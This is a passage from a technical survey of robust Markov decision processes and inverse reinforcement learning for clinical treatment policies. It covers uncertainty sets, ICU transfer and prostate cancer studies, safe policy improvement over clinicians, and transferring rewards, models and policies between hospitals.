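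Under state-action rectangularity, every state-action pair has its own set of plausible transition probabilities, such as an interval around each estimate. Under state rectangularity, each state has its own set, but the probabilities for different treatments in that state can depend on the same unknown. Suppose treatment A works with probability *p* and treatment B with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. State rectangularity keeps this link, so giving each treatment to half the patients guarantees a success rate of 0.5. State-action rectangularity lets the opponent set both probabilities to 0.3, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.3.

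Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study a third kind, based on a small number of underlying factors:

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) *w*ᵢ(*s′*).

Each factor *w*ᵢ is an uncertain probability distribution over next states. The weights *u*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) are known and nonnegative, and they add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Factor-based rectangularity means that each factor can take its worst value independently of the others. State-action rectangularity is the special case with a separate factor for each pair.

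| Transition uncertainty set | What varies independently | Best robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | Each state-action pair | Uses the current state, deterministic |
| State rectangular and convex | Each state | Uses the current state, may randomise |
| Factor-based rectangular | Each factor | Uses the current state, deterministic |
| Not rectangular | Depends on the set | May use the patient's whole history |

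Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that a fast method for doing so could also quickly decide whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a well-known hard problem.

### When independent worst cases are too pessimistic

Suppose patients must survive two phases of an illness, and one trait of the local population, θ, affects survival in both. Under treatment 1, the chance of survival is 0.90 − 0.10θ in the first phase and 0.80 + 0.10θ in the second, where θ is between 0 and 1. Overall survival, the product of the two, is 0.72 when θ is 0 or 1 and slightly higher in between, so under treatment 1 it is always at least 0.72.

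If the worst case is chosen independently for each phase, the calculation uses 0.80 for both and gives 0.64. This would require θ to be 1 in the first phase and 0 in the second, which is impossible for a single population. If treatment 2 is known to give 0.70, the independent calculation selects it, although treatment 1 is better for every possible θ. The relative gap grows with the length of the illness. The independent guarantee is 89% of the true one for one pair of phases, but only about 55% for five pairs (0.107 compared with 0.193).

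If θ lowered survival in both phases, both worst cases would occur at θ = 1, so assuming independence would add no pessimism. The added pessimism comes from factors that help patients in some states and harm them in others. Fluid may be such a factor in septic shock, since more fluid was associated with lower mortality in one class of patients and higher mortality in another.

Factor-based rectangularity does not fully solve this problem. In an example from Goyal and Grand-Clement, one treatment leads from two different states to the same uncertain distribution *w* over next states. The smallest rectangular set that contains this model also allows different distributions from the two states, which the factor model rules out. However, if rewards do not depend on the next state, both sets have the same worst case, because the *w* with the lowest expected value is the same from either state.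 The argument extends to every factor-based rectangular set, because the weights are never negative. Factors therefore reduce pessimism only if they let the analyst justify narrower ranges. They also cannot represent a trait like θ that pushes two transitions in opposite directions.

Another remedy is to limit how far the probabilities can move from their estimates in total. If many estimates contain independent random errors, it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong in the most harmful direction. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton add this limit, called an "uncertainty budget", to a model of drug treatment for glycaemic control (keeping blood sugar in range) in type 2 diabetes. The budget sets the balance between average and worst-case performance. A budget of zero gives the ordinary optimal policy, and a large enough one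 protects against all the probabilities in the original intervals. Setting a separate budget for each state preserves rectangularity, but sharing one across several states generally does not.

### Uncertain rewards and dynamics together

A hospital may be unsure both what to value and how patients respond. The uncertainty set then contains pairs (*r*, P). The return depends on the rewards only through the expected reward at each step,

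*r̂*(*s*, *a*) = Σₛ′ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*),

so the set that matters is the one containing all plausible pairs (*r̂*, P). Grand-Clément proves that the theory of the robust Bellman equation carries over if this second set is state rectangular, convex, closed and bounded. If rewards do not depend on the next state, *r̂* equals *r* and a convex set stays convex. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on joint uncertainty make this assumption.

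When rewards depend on the next state, convexity can fail. Suppose that in one plausible model a patient in shock never recovers in the next block and recovery has a reward of 0, while in another the patient always recovers and recovery has a reward of 1. The expected rewards are 0 and 1. The model halfway between them has a recovery probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.25. The second set is not convex because it does not contain the midpoint of the two original pairs, which has a recovery probability of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5.

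Grand-Clément (2026) uses this failure to show that evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, even when the original set is convex and state rectangular. The proof needs only one uncertain step, in which the opponent chooses the probability *x*ⱼ of moving to each point *j* in a network where some points are linked. The reward for arriving at *j* is minus the total probability of the points linked to it. The lowest possible expected reward is then −1 + 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other. If that group has four points, the worst case is −0.75. Finding the size of the largest such group is known to be NP-hard, so computing the worst-case return is too. Grand-Clément acknowledges using ChatGPT to find the proof.

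The construction ties rewards to transition probabilities in a way that few clinical models would. ICU-Sepsis gives its reward when the patient reaches the survival state, so its rewards do depend on the next state. An analyst could remove this dependence by attaching the reward to the survival state itself, as long as the value of survival does not depend on how the patient got there.

Under joint uncertainty, state rectangularity must also cover the rewards, so the opponent can value survival differently in each state, a problem that reward sets avoid. An analyst with a list of complete reward functions and a rectangular set of dynamics can check a given policy without this distortion by computing its worst-case return separately for each reward function and taking the lowest. Finding the best policy is harder, because the choice of one reward function affects all states at once.

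### Multi-model decision processes

The analyst can list several complete models instead of putting an interval around each estimate. A multi-model MDP consists of *K* models with the same states and treatments but different transition probabilities and possibly different rewards. Each model may represent a hospital or a population. The analyst then looks for one policy with the highest weighted average return across the models, or with the highest worst-case return. In the example with two phases, models with θ = 0 and θ = 1 give the correct guarantee of 0.72, because both phases in each model come from the same population.

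This accuracy makes the problem much harder to solve. Under *K* rewards, a policy has a single occupancy measure. Under *K* models it has *K* of them, and they must all come from the same treatment probabilities:

μₖ(*s*, *a*) = π(*a* | *s*) × Σₐ′ μₖ(*s*, *a′*) for every model *k*.

The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) describes finding the optimal robust policy as intractable in general, and cites a multi-model study of cholesterol management by Steimle and colleagues. A computer can check all 1,024 deterministic policies for a model with ten states and two treatments, but it cannot check every policy for a model the size of ICU-Sepsis.

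The best policy may also depend on the patient's history, because earlier responses show which model is correct. In an example from Grand-Clément, one treatment always works in the first model and always fails in the second, and the other treatment does the opposite. Patients relapse and need treatment every second period, and each success is worth 1. A policy that doesn't use this history can do no better than choose at random each time, which guarantees 2.37 when γ is 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once and then always uses the treatment that works guarantees 4.29. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the advantage disappears if the set also contains every average of the two models.

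Using history adds to the computation required. With two possible test results and two treatments, a policy must cover 682 histories over five visits and about 10³⁹ over 65 visits. Researchers therefore use neural networks to summarise the history, although this doesn't guarantee finding the best policy.

### Earlier transfer to intensive care

Grand-Clément and colleagues asked when hospitals should move patients from a general ward to intensive care before they deteriorate. They used data from 174,632 hospitalisations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Their MDP has ten levels of severity, based on a risk score that the hospitals update every six hours. A policy specifies whether to transfer the patient or wait at each update. A patient who is not transferred may change level, recover, die, or "crash" and need an emergency transfer.

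The reward is highest for recovery on the ward, followed by recovery after an early transfer and then recovery after a crash. This ranking reflects patients' outcomes and the use of scarce beds. In the model, 47.6% of patients die after a crash but only 0.09% after an early transfer. Both figures are averages from the records, so part of the difference may reflect which patients doctors chose to transfer early.

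Under reasonable conditions, the best policy transfers every patient above a certain severity. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the robust policy's threshold is never higher than the ordinary policy's, so it transfers at least as many patients. This is because an early transfer has a known value in the model, while the value of waiting depends on uncertain transition probabilities, so assuming the worst makes waiting less attractive. With their chosen rewards, the ordinary policy transferred patients from level 6 upwards and the robust policy from level 5 upwards. In a simulation of a whole hospital, the ordinary policy transferred 10.2% of patients early and the robust policy transferred 27.1%.

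The result can reverse when beds are the main concern. Suppose average occupancy of the intensive care unit must stay below 72%. Under the estimated probabilities, a threshold of 5 has the lowest mortality of the thresholds that meet this limit. In an unfavourable but plausible case, however, occupancy reaches 74.0%. A manager who plans for the worst case would therefore choose a threshold of 6, which keeps occupancy at 71.9%. Whether a robust policy treats more or fewer patients depends on which outcome the analyst protects.

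In the simulation, adverse errors in the transition probabilities affected hospital mortality more than random ones. When Grand-Clément and colleagues drew 20 sets of probabilities at random from the 95% confidence intervals, mortality differed from the original estimate by at most 8.8%. The worst cases raised mortality by 18% to 23% in their narrowest uncertainty set and by 40% to 50% in the two others, although the permitted changes in individual probabilities were mostly below one percentage point. The published version, *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies*, reaches the same main conclusions. The study did not test these policies on patients, and their thresholds change with the rewards.

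### Prostate cancer with shifted dynamics and inaccurate tests

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when to pause and resume abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment removes the cells that respond to the drug, which lets resistant cells grow without competition. An existing rule, AT50, pauses treatment when prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of tumour size, falls below half its starting value, and resumes treatment when PSA returns to the starting value.

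The work, from October 2026, uses a simulator that earlier researchers fitted to 32 patients. Each simulated patient has a hidden mix of sensitive and resistant cells. The policy decides every month for up to 65 months, using all past PSA results and treatments. Its return is the number of months before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size.

To represent shifted dynamics, Xie and colleagues drew 32 alternative pairs of values for how fast the cells grow and how strongly sensitive cells suppress resistant ones. In a share ρ of the months, an opponent picks the pair that is worst for the policy, and in the other months the simulator picks one at random. They trained robust policies with ρ set to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. The table compares the policy trained with ρ = 0.25 with one trained only on the fitted model, by average months without progression in 1,000 new simulated patients.

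| Test condition | Ordinary training | Robust training | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, exact PSA | 50.4 | 48.8 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Random dynamics each month | 45.7 | 53.3 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Opponent picks in 25% of months | 39.1 | 46.6 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| Opponent picks every month | 17.5 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| PSA errors of up to about 20% | 33.0 | 38.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |

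Robust training lost 1.6 months when the fitted model was right and gained between 5.7 and 7.6 months in the other conditions. It also protected individual patients better. When the opponent chose every month, 29.1% of patients under the ordinary policy had tumours that progressed more than three months earlier than under continuous treatment, compared with 0.6% under the robust policy and 65.1% under AT50.

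Training a policy against shifted dynamics did not fully protect it against inaccurate PSA results. When the tests were inaccurate, that policy reached 38.7 months, compared with 44.5 for a policy that Xie and colleagues trained with inaccurate results. With the fitted model and exact PSA results, the policy trained with inaccurate results reached 45.9 months, which was lower than the other policy's result. A hospital whose laboratory is less precise than the one that supplied the model's data would therefore need to include measurement error in training.

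The benefit was smaller for dynamics not used in training. With 32 newly drawn pairs and the opponent choosing every month, the robust policy's lead over the ordinary one fell from 5.8 months to 1.9. The new pairs came from the same distribution as the old ones, so this was a fairly mild test. All three robust policies were trained with both varied dynamics and an opponent, so it is hard to tell how much the opponent contributed. The harshest condition also has the same weakness as independent worst cases, because the opponent can choose new dynamics every month, and a tumour's biology is unlikely to switch each month to whatever suits the current treatment least.

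### Improving on clinicians under all plausible dynamics

A high guaranteed return does not ensure that a policy is at least as good as current care. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore optimise the worst-case improvement over a baseline policy. If the baseline is the clinicians' behaviour policy *b*, the problem is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [J(π, P) − J(*b*, P)].

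Both policies are evaluated under the same dynamics, so keeping the clinicians' policy gives an improvement of exactly zero, and the optimal value is never negative. If the true dynamics are in 𝒫, the chosen policy is no worse than clinicians on average, which is the second meaning of "safe" in this field.

A hypothetical case with two plausible models shows how this differs from maximin.

| Policy | Survival in model 1 | Survival in model 2 | Lowest survival | Smallest improvement |
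|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 |
| X | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.05 |

Maximin selects Y, which would lower survival by 5 percentage points if model 2 were correct. The new criterion selects X. A cruder test would adopt a policy only if its lowest survival exceeded the clinicians' highest. It would reject X because X's lowest survival is 0.72 and the clinicians' highest is 0.85, even though X has higher survival than the clinicians in both models.

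The method can also follow the clinicians in states where the dynamics are poorly known and depart from them where the evidence is good. That suits hospital records, which contain many examples of common treatments and few of rare ones. The policy is again hard to compute, because the opponent has to find dynamics that are both bad for the new policy and good for the clinicians, so the robust Bellman equation no longer applies. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow show that the problem is NP-hard and propose an approximate algorithm. The baseline also has to be the practice of the hospital that will use the policy.

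### How large the transition set should be

Most methods base the size of the set 𝒫 on sampling error. If 𝒫 contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, the robust policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least 95% probability. That 95% must apply to all the transition probabilities together. In a model with ten states, if each state's intervals have a 95% chance of containing the true values and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten sets of intervals are correct is about 60%.

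Such a set shrinks as the number of patient records grows. If 10 of 40 patients get worse after a treatment, the estimated probability is 0.25 and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.38. With 1,000 of 4,000 patients, it runs from 0.237 to 0.263. The second interval describes the average over the hospitals that supplied the data. It can be very narrow even if those hospitals differ widely, and adding more patients from them will not widen it.

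To cover another hospital, the analyst needs to add the variation between hospitals. Suppose the true probabilities vary around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A range for a new hospital drawn from the same population then has a half-width of about

1.96 × √(0.05² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.10,

where 0.007 is the sampling error with 4,000 patients. The range is 0.15 to 0.35, more than seven times as wide as the interval for the average.

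The raw spread between hospitals overstates how much they differ, because it includes chance. With 40 patients per hospital, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so hospitals with identical dynamics would still appear to differ. The analyst has to subtract the variation due to chance, and needs enough hospitals to estimate what remains. Differences also tend to occur together. If patients at one hospital are frailer, many of its transition probabilities will be worse, and a separate range for each probability would lose that connection. A list of hospital models preserves the connection, but only covers hospitals that resemble one on the list.

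Neither the intensive-care study nor the prostate-cancer study based the size of its uncertainty set on differences between hospitals. In the intensive-care study, Grand-Clément and colleagues pooled data from the 21 hospitals into one transition matrix and based their sets on sampling error, so their worst cases do not show how a policy would perform at the least typical hospital. One of their factor-based sets also mismeasures sampling error, because they simulated 10,000 matrices and divided the spread of the results by √10,000. Running more simulations would therefore shrink the set without any new patient data.

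Xie and colleagues varied two biological values around their estimates. They suggest choosing ρ in training to match the shift expected in use. In their tests, the best ρ rose with the size of the shift, but the choice mattered little. Against an opponent who chose every month, the three robust policies reached 23.3 to 25.1 months.

Using a larger set, even a realistic one, can only lower the guaranteed return, which may drop below what clinicians already achieve. The worst-case improvement over clinicians cannot fall below zero, but with a wide enough set the best choice may be to leave their policy unchanged. A set based on sampling error gives a higher guarantee, but only for hospitals whose dynamics match the pooled average, and the guarantee does not apply to a hospital outside the set.

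## Moving a reward, a model or a policy to another hospital

A hospital can reuse the policy, the reward function or the transition probabilities from another hospital's treatment model. Reusing the policy requires no local calculation, but any difference in how patients respond directly affects the results. Reusing the reward function lets the hospital plan with its own transition probabilities, which it must first estimate. Reusing the transition probabilities helps a hospital that has too few records to estimate its own.

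### An unchanged policy

Suppose a second hospital follows a policy π exactly and judges it by the same reward *r*(*s*, *a*), which lies between 0 and *R*_max, but has transition probabilities P′ instead of P. For every state and treatment, the L1 distance between the two lists of probabilities, which is the sum of their absolute differences, is at most *d*. An L1 distance of 0.1 means that 5 patients in 100 end up in a different next state.

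Let *v*(*s*) and *v′*(*s*) be the expected returns from state *s* at the two hospitals. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives, for the treatment *a* that π chooses,

*v′*(*s*) − *v*(*s*) = γ Σ P′(*s′* | *s*, *a*)[*v′*(*s′*) − *v*(*s′*)] + γ Σ [P′(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − P(*s′* | *s*, *a*)] *v*(*s′*).

The second sum moves a share of at most *d*/2 of patients between states, and the values of two states differ by at most *R*_max/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest change in value for any state, then

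Δ ≤ γΔ + γ*dR*_max/(2(1 − γ)), so Δ ≤ γ*dR*_max/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9, *R*_max = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 4.5 out of a maximum return of 10. If the reward depends on the next state, the γ in the numerator disappears and the bound rises to 5.

The bound is loose, partly because it keeps charging for patients who have already lost everything. Imagine two identical patients, one at each hospital. At each step they can move together with a probability of at least 0.95, so after *t* steps they are still in the same state with a probability of at least 0.95ᵗ, and until they separate they earn the same rewards. The loss is therefore at most

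1/(1 − 0.9) − 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1.

This limit is reached if patients at the first hospital stay forever in a state worth 1 per step, while at the second hospital 5% of the patients in that state move at each step to a permanent state worth 0.

Real hospitals are unlikely to differ by the maximum amount in every state. The exact change in return is

J(π, P′) − J(π, P) = γ Σ μ′(*s*, *a*) Σ [P′(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − P(*s′* | *s*, *a*)] *v*(*s′*),

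where μ′ is the policy's occupancy measure at the second hospital. Suppose the dynamics differ only in states where patients spend a fifth of their discounted time, and the possible next states there differ in value by at most 3. The loss is then at most 0.9 × 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.27. Changes that help some patients and harm others also cancel in this formula, but not in the bound.

The bound is a poor test of whether a policy can be moved to another hospital. With γ = 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, and *d* = 0.1, it allows a loss of 495 when the maximum return is 100. The distance *d* is also hard to measure, because with few records even identical hospitals appear to differ by chance.

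A robust guarantee holds unchanged at the second hospital if that hospital's dynamics lie inside the transition uncertainty set and its reward lies inside the reward set. If the dynamics lie outside the set but within *d* of some member, the guarantee falls by at most the bound above. The guarantee also assumes a particular mix of arriving patients. A hospital with sicker patients may fall below the guaranteed average even if each patient responds as predicted.

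Strategies A and B from the earlier sections have different scores at a second hospital, and they show how badly an unchanged policy can do there.

| Hospital and strategy | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, A | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| First hospital, B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Second hospital, A | 95 | 72 | 72 |
| Second hospital, B | 85 | 60 | 60 |

Maximin chose B at the first hospital because it guaranteed 90. If the second hospital adopts B, the guarantee is only 60. If it solves the problem again with its own scores, it chooses A, which guarantees 72. Mixing the strategies does not help there, because A is better under both weightings. On a scale of 0 to 100 with γ = 0.9, a fall from 90 to 60 can happen when only about 5 patients in 100 move to a different state at each step than they would have at the first hospital.

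A single protocol for both hospitals would also give the first hospital a weaker guarantee. The best guarantee across all four combinations of hospital and weighting is 71.25, which requires giving A to about 94% of patients, whereas the first hospital could have guaranteed 90 by using B alone.

### A reward learned at one hospital

Re-solving the problem was easy in this example because both weightings were known. A hospital that adopts a reward inferred from another hospital's decisions may plan for the wrong goal, even if it models its own dynamics exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the inferred reward can be completely wrong wherever the dynamics differ.

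Their theorem applies to any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any list of numbers *L*(*s*, *a*), one for each state and treatment. For each such choice, there is a second reward with the same expected value as the true one for every state and treatment at the first hospital, but with expected value *L*(*s*, *a*) at the second hospital wherever the transition probabilities differ. Clinicians' decisions at the first hospital depend only on expected values there, so even unlimited records from that hospital cannot distinguish the two rewards.

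For example, suppose a dose stabilises 50% of patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second. The true reward is 1 if the patient becomes stable and 0 if shock continues, so its expected value at the first hospital is 0.5. Any reward of 0.5 + *c* for becoming stable and 0.5 − *c* for continued shock has the same expected value there, but at the second hospital its expected value is 0.5 + 0.2*c*. The true reward has *c* = 0.5, which gives 0.6. With *c* = −0.5, the reward is higher for continued shock and the expected value is 0.4. With *c* = −52.5, it is −10.

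The last case depends on an extreme reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, *c* must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the expected value at the second hospital is between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, for rewards between 0 and *R*_max, two rewards that agree at the first hospital can differ by at most *dR*_max per step at the second. These differences can still add up to a large error over a long illness. With *d* = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the error can reach 2 out of a maximum return of 10.

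The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and treatment, two rewards with the same expected values are identical, so this ambiguity disappears. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier analyses did not capture this ambiguity because they were limited to simpler rewards.

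But potential shaping causes a different problem for these simpler rewards. Suppose that 90% of patients survive if they become stable after a first dose, and 60% survive if they stay in shock. At the first hospital, the high dose stabilises 70% of patients and the low dose 50%, so the probability of survival is 0.81 with the high dose and 0.75 with the low dose. A reward for survival explains why clinicians there give the high dose, but so does a shaped reward of 0.06 for the high dose, 0 for the low dose and an average of 0 for everything that follows.

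At the second hospital, the high dose stabilises only 40% of patients, while the low dose still stabilises 50%. Survival is now 0.72 with the high dose and 0.75 with the low dose. The survival reward leads to the low dose, but the shaped reward still leads to the high dose.

The reward here includes a fixed bonus for each dose, based on the average potential of the states that followed it at the first hospital. Potential shaping would have been harmless if the reward had kept the potential of each next state as a separate term, because that term would have changed with each hospital's dynamics.

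A reward based only on outcomes, such as survival and arrhythmias, avoids this problem unless clinicians also care about something those outcomes leave out. The outcomes must also be defined the same way at both hospitals, unlike survival in the AI Clinician's training and test data.

### Records from hospitals with different dynamics

Observing clinicians at two hospitals may reveal more about a goal they share than observing clinicians at one. If a treatment works well at one hospital and poorly at the other, clinicians who want patients to recover will use it only where it works well, while clinicians who prefer the treatment regardless of outcome will use it at both.

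Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for rewards that depend on the state and treatment, and credit it to Rolland and colleagues. They assume that experts choose somewhat at random, as in the maximum-entropy model, and that both experts have the same reward. Records from a hospital with dynamics P then determine the reward except for terms of the form

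Φ(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) Φ(*s′*),

where Φ can be any potential. With records from two hospitals, a term stays hidden only if it has this form under both sets of dynamics. A constant always does, and it is harmless in a model that continues indefinitely. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when

rank[*E* − γP⁰, *E* − γP¹] = 2|*S*| − 1.

Here |*S*| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ are the two hospitals' transition matrices, and *E* is a matrix that copies each state's potential to all the treatments available there. Each half of the combined matrix has |*S*| independent columns. The condition holds when the column spaces of the two halves share only the constant vectors.

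The condition requires patients at the two hospitals to respond differently in a wide range of situations. If a potential has the same average after every treatment at both hospitals, its term cannot be detected at either. Each state-treatment pair whose transition probabilities differ can rule out at most one independent potential. A model with 716 states and 25 treatments therefore needs differences in at least 715 of its 17,900 pairs. Two hospitals that differ only in how a few groups of very sick patients respond cannot meet the condition.

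Even when the rank condition holds, finite records may not be enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, in which the experts prefer the second state. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however small that effect is, but a reward with the opposite sign makes both experts look nearly optimal. A policy optimized for that reward does badly in a third environment, where actions matter. The clinical equivalent would be inferring doctors' goals from treatments that barely affect the patient.

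They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how differently the two sets of hidden terms are oriented. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant. The second angle, θ₂, determines the guarantee. If each expert falls at most ε̂ short of the best policy under the inferred reward, then the policy computed from that reward loses at most

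ε̂/(ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

in any environment with the same states and treatments. The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem and on how randomly the experts choose. Reducing θ₂ from 60 degrees to 6 degrees makes the bound about 91 times larger.

The constants make the guarantee too weak for clinical models. In the standard maximum-entropy version, the bound includes the factors |*A*|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)) and exp(2*R*/(τ(1 − γ))), where |*A*| is the number of treatments, *R* is the largest absolute reward and τ measures how randomly the experts choose. With 25 treatments, γ = 0.9 and *R* = τ = 1, these two factors alone multiply to about 3 × 10²⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say future work may improve them. Assuming another form of randomness in the experts' choices avoids the exponential factor, but nobody has shown that clinicians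 choose that way.

With records from only one expert, a reward can still transfer to similar dynamics. Once the error from limited records is small enough, the bound on the loss grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. This angle is small when their transition probabilities are close. Two source hospitals should therefore differ as much as possible, but a hospital that borrows a reward from a single source should closely resemble that source.

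Both results depend on assumptions that hospitals may not satisfy. Clinicians at the source hospitals must have the same goals, every state in the model must occur at each hospital, and every treatment must have some chance of being given. A hospital that never uses a particular drug violates the last assumption.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory only on a grid where wind pushes a moving agent off course. They inferred a reward from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and then tested it with a south wind and with scrambled controls. The reward transferred better when the wind was stronger, because the experts' environments then differed more. The smallest test used 1,000 recorded paths from each expert.

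### Choosing where to learn next

When a research group can obtain records from several hospitals, it can look for the hospital whose decisions would reveal most about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for making this choice. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the randomness of the expert's choices is also known. The method has two phases:

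1. Request demonstrations from each available environment in turn, until the estimated weights are roughly right.
2. For each environment, compute how strongly the best policy there depends on each combination of weights, and compare this with the information already collected. Request the next demonstration from the environment with the most to add, update the weights and repeat.

For example, suppose the reward has two unknown weights, and the information collected so far is 100 units on the first and 1 on the second. Records from hospital X would add 10 units on the first weight, and records from hospital Y would add 0.5 on the second. The method chooses Y, even though X offers more information in total, because Y would increase the information on the second weight by 50%, while X would increase the information on the first by only 10%.

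Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. Taking every environment in turn has a weaker guarantee when there are many environments, because it keeps requesting demonstrations from ones where another demonstration would add little information.

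For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but affect decisions in none of the available ones. For example, if all the source hospitals lack dialysis, their clinicians' decisions may not reveal how they weigh the burden of dialysis against survival. A hospital that offers dialysis then needs another source of evidence, such as its own clinicians or patients.

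In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In some sets, the environments all differed from each other about equally, while in others some were similar and some were isolated. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly diverse environments | Unevenly diverse environments |
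|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the environments were unevenly diverse. The version without the first phase did slightly better, which suggests that the method works with less preparation than the theory assumes. A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a simple copy of the expert's behaviour. This suggests that the advantage often claimed for IRL, that a learned reward should transfer better than copied behaviour, may depend on seeing the expert under different dynamics.

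A second experiment used 100 mazes with rewards at three goals. Active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy of the turn-by-turn method with 100. This method often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that all the other positions were worth the same. Similarly, a hospital where few patients recover could still provide useful evidence about clinicians' goals.

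Villin and colleagues tested the method only in simulated environments whose dynamics they knew exactly. A research group cannot change how a hospital's patients respond, but it can choose which hospital to ask for records next. It would have to estimate each hospital's dynamics before it could judge how much that hospital's records would add, and this may require many of the records that the method is meant to make unnecessary. The method may be better suited to choosing which simulated patients to show to clinicians when asking what they would do.

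### Borrowing a model when local records are scarce

A hospital can plan with its local dynamics only if it has enough records to estimate them. *Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi, 2020) studies a hospital with few records that can borrow transition probabilities and a policy from a larger hospital. Its method, counterfactually guided policy transfer (CFPT), uses the borrowed probabilities to work out what might have happened to local patients under other treatments.

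It treats each patient's next state as the result of the transition probabilities and chance. Every possible next state *j* receives a random number *g*ⱼ, and the patient moves to the state with the highest value of

log P(*j* | *s*, *a*) + *g*ⱼ.

The method then repeats these steps:

1. Take a recorded local patient and draw random numbers that are consistent with what happened. Use the local transition probabilities for some draws and the borrowed ones for others.
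2. Keep the random numbers fixed, replace the recorded treatment with the one that the current policy recommends, and compute the patient's new course.
3. Add many such courses to the local estimate of the dynamics, with most of the weight on what actually happened.
4. Compute a better policy from this estimate, with a penalty for departing from the borrowed policy.

Keeping the random numbers fixed prevents implausible reversals. Suppose a patient recovered under the recorded treatment, and another treatment raises the probability of recovery from 0.5 to 0.6 while making every other outcome less likely. Then the patient also recovers in the imagined course under the other treatment. Killian and colleagues prove that mixing in the borrowed probabilities preserves this property.

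CFPT was tested in a sepsis simulator where the treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 if the patient is discharged with normal vital signs and −1 if the patient dies. The source hospital had 10,000 recorded courses of treatment, 10% of them from patients with diabetes, whose blood glucose responds less predictably to treatment. The target hospital had 2,000, and the share from patients with diabetes varied from 0% to 100%. Diabetes status was available to the simulated clinicians but not to the learning methods, so a difference between the hospitals in the share of patients with diabetes appeared in the methods' data as a difference in how patients responded to treatment.

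The next table shows the average reward when 80% of the target's patients had diabetes. It compares the actual result in the simulator with an importance-sampling estimate from the target's records.

| Policy used at the target hospital | Actual reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the target's records only | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Learned from both hospitals' pooled records | −0.48 | 0.98 |
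| Source policy, unchanged | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| Learned from the target's records, with a penalty for departing from the source policy | −0.34 | 0.63 |
| CFPT without the source's transition probabilities | −0.21 | 0.77 |
| CFPT | −0.15 | 0.73 |
| Copy of the target clinicians' recorded decisions | −0.21 | 0.98 |
| Target clinicians | 0.15 | not applicable |

CFPT had the best actual result of the policies learned without knowledge of diabetes. Using the source policy unchanged worked better than pooling the records, probably because the 10,000 source courses, mostly from patients without diabetes, dominated the pooled estimate of the dynamics.

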